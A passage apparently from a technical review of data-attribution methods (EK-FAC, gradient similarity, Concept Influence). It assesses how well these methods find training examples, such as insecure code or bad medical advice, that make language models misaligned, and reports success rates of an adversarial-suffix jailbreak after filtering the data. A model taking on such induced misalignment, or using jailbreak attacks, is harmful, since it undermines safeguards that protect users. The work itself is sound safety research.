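The connection is strong in Mistral after fine-tuning and weak in Qwen. Before fine-tuning, Mistral's scores pointed slightly the wrong way, so they would not have helped in deciding whether to include the insecure code. When Qwen's gradients were computed on Mistral's harmful answers, the secure code scored higher than the insecure code in about three-quarters of pairs. The choice of harmful answers can therefore reverse the apparent direction of influence, even when the training data and the model used to compute the gradients stay the same.

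AUC measures how well a score recovers the labels, not how much each example changes the model. Paulo and colleagues compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, on a mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC. But removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those that WildGuard ranked highest.

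Reddy and colleagues did retrain in a second experiment, which aimed to find ordinary-looking data that weakens a model's safety. They scored 939,343 examples from Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, against a collection of unsafe answers. They removed the 20% with the highest scores and trained several models on the rest, with three seeds each. They then measured how often an attack that adds a specially chosen string to a harmful request succeeded:

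| Model | All data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

The data with high scores was clearly worth removing. All the scores came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters that had not been fine-tuned on the dataset, so scores from one model can be useful for other models in this task.

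A contrast that isolates a grammatical feature doesn't necessarily isolate what makes a model unsafe. When each example was scored by its similarity to unsafe answers minus its similarity to safe answers to the same requests, the success rates on the three smaller models were 46.3%, 35.3% and 49.0%, all worse than with similarity to the unsafe answers alone.

Reddy and colleagues say they can leave out the curvature because they need only a ranking, but this is a weak reason, since curvature affects the ranking too. Their retraining results are a better defence, although they did not compare these results with those from a version of the score that includes the curvature.

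For Llama 3.2, removing more data helped only up to 20%. The attack succeeded 35.0% of the time with 5% of the data removed, 33.7% with 10%, 30.3% with 20% and 39.0% with 40%. The paper concludes that somewhere past 20%, no harmful examples are left for the gradient score to find, and useful ones start to be removed. This is plausible, but losing 40% of the data could also raise the success rate regardless of which examples are removed, and the paper tested random removal only at 20%. No experiment removed the lowest-scoring examples, so the paper didn't test whether those protect the model.

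### Influence on a concept

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the validation gradient with the gradient of a concept inside the network, such as a direction in its internal activity associated with "evil" answers. It keeps the inverse Hessian, approximated with EK-FAC. The new gradient is meant to prevent training texts from scoring highly merely because they share wording with one test answer.

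Concept Influence was tested on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four datasets that included insecure code and bad medical advice. Half of each dataset was harmful and half was ordinary. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially lowered the models' ratings for evil or flattering answers in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence values. Training on the full insecure code dataset gave an evil rating of about 1 out of 100, and training only on a high-scoring subset gave a rating about ten times higher.

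Kowal and colleagues replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix only as a step in deriving two faster methods. Those methods also replace the parameter gradients with measurements of the network's activity, so their success is weak evidence about the gradient inner product. The faster method scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence values, but it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples in a dataset of mathematical mistakes.

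They also removed the lowest-scoring examples, expecting the ratings to rise. This is a weaker test of protection than Paulo and colleagues' version, in which every example was bad advice. When half the data is ordinary, removing low-scoring examples leaves a larger share of harmful ones, and that alone could raise the ratings.

In a further test on real conversations, they fine-tuned a model on only the examples that looked safest. When the faster activity-based method chose 5% of the data, the model's evil rating was 0.8, compared with 2.3 after training on all the data. But the rating before fine-tuning was about 0.5, so even training on the lowest-scoring examples did not make the model safer.
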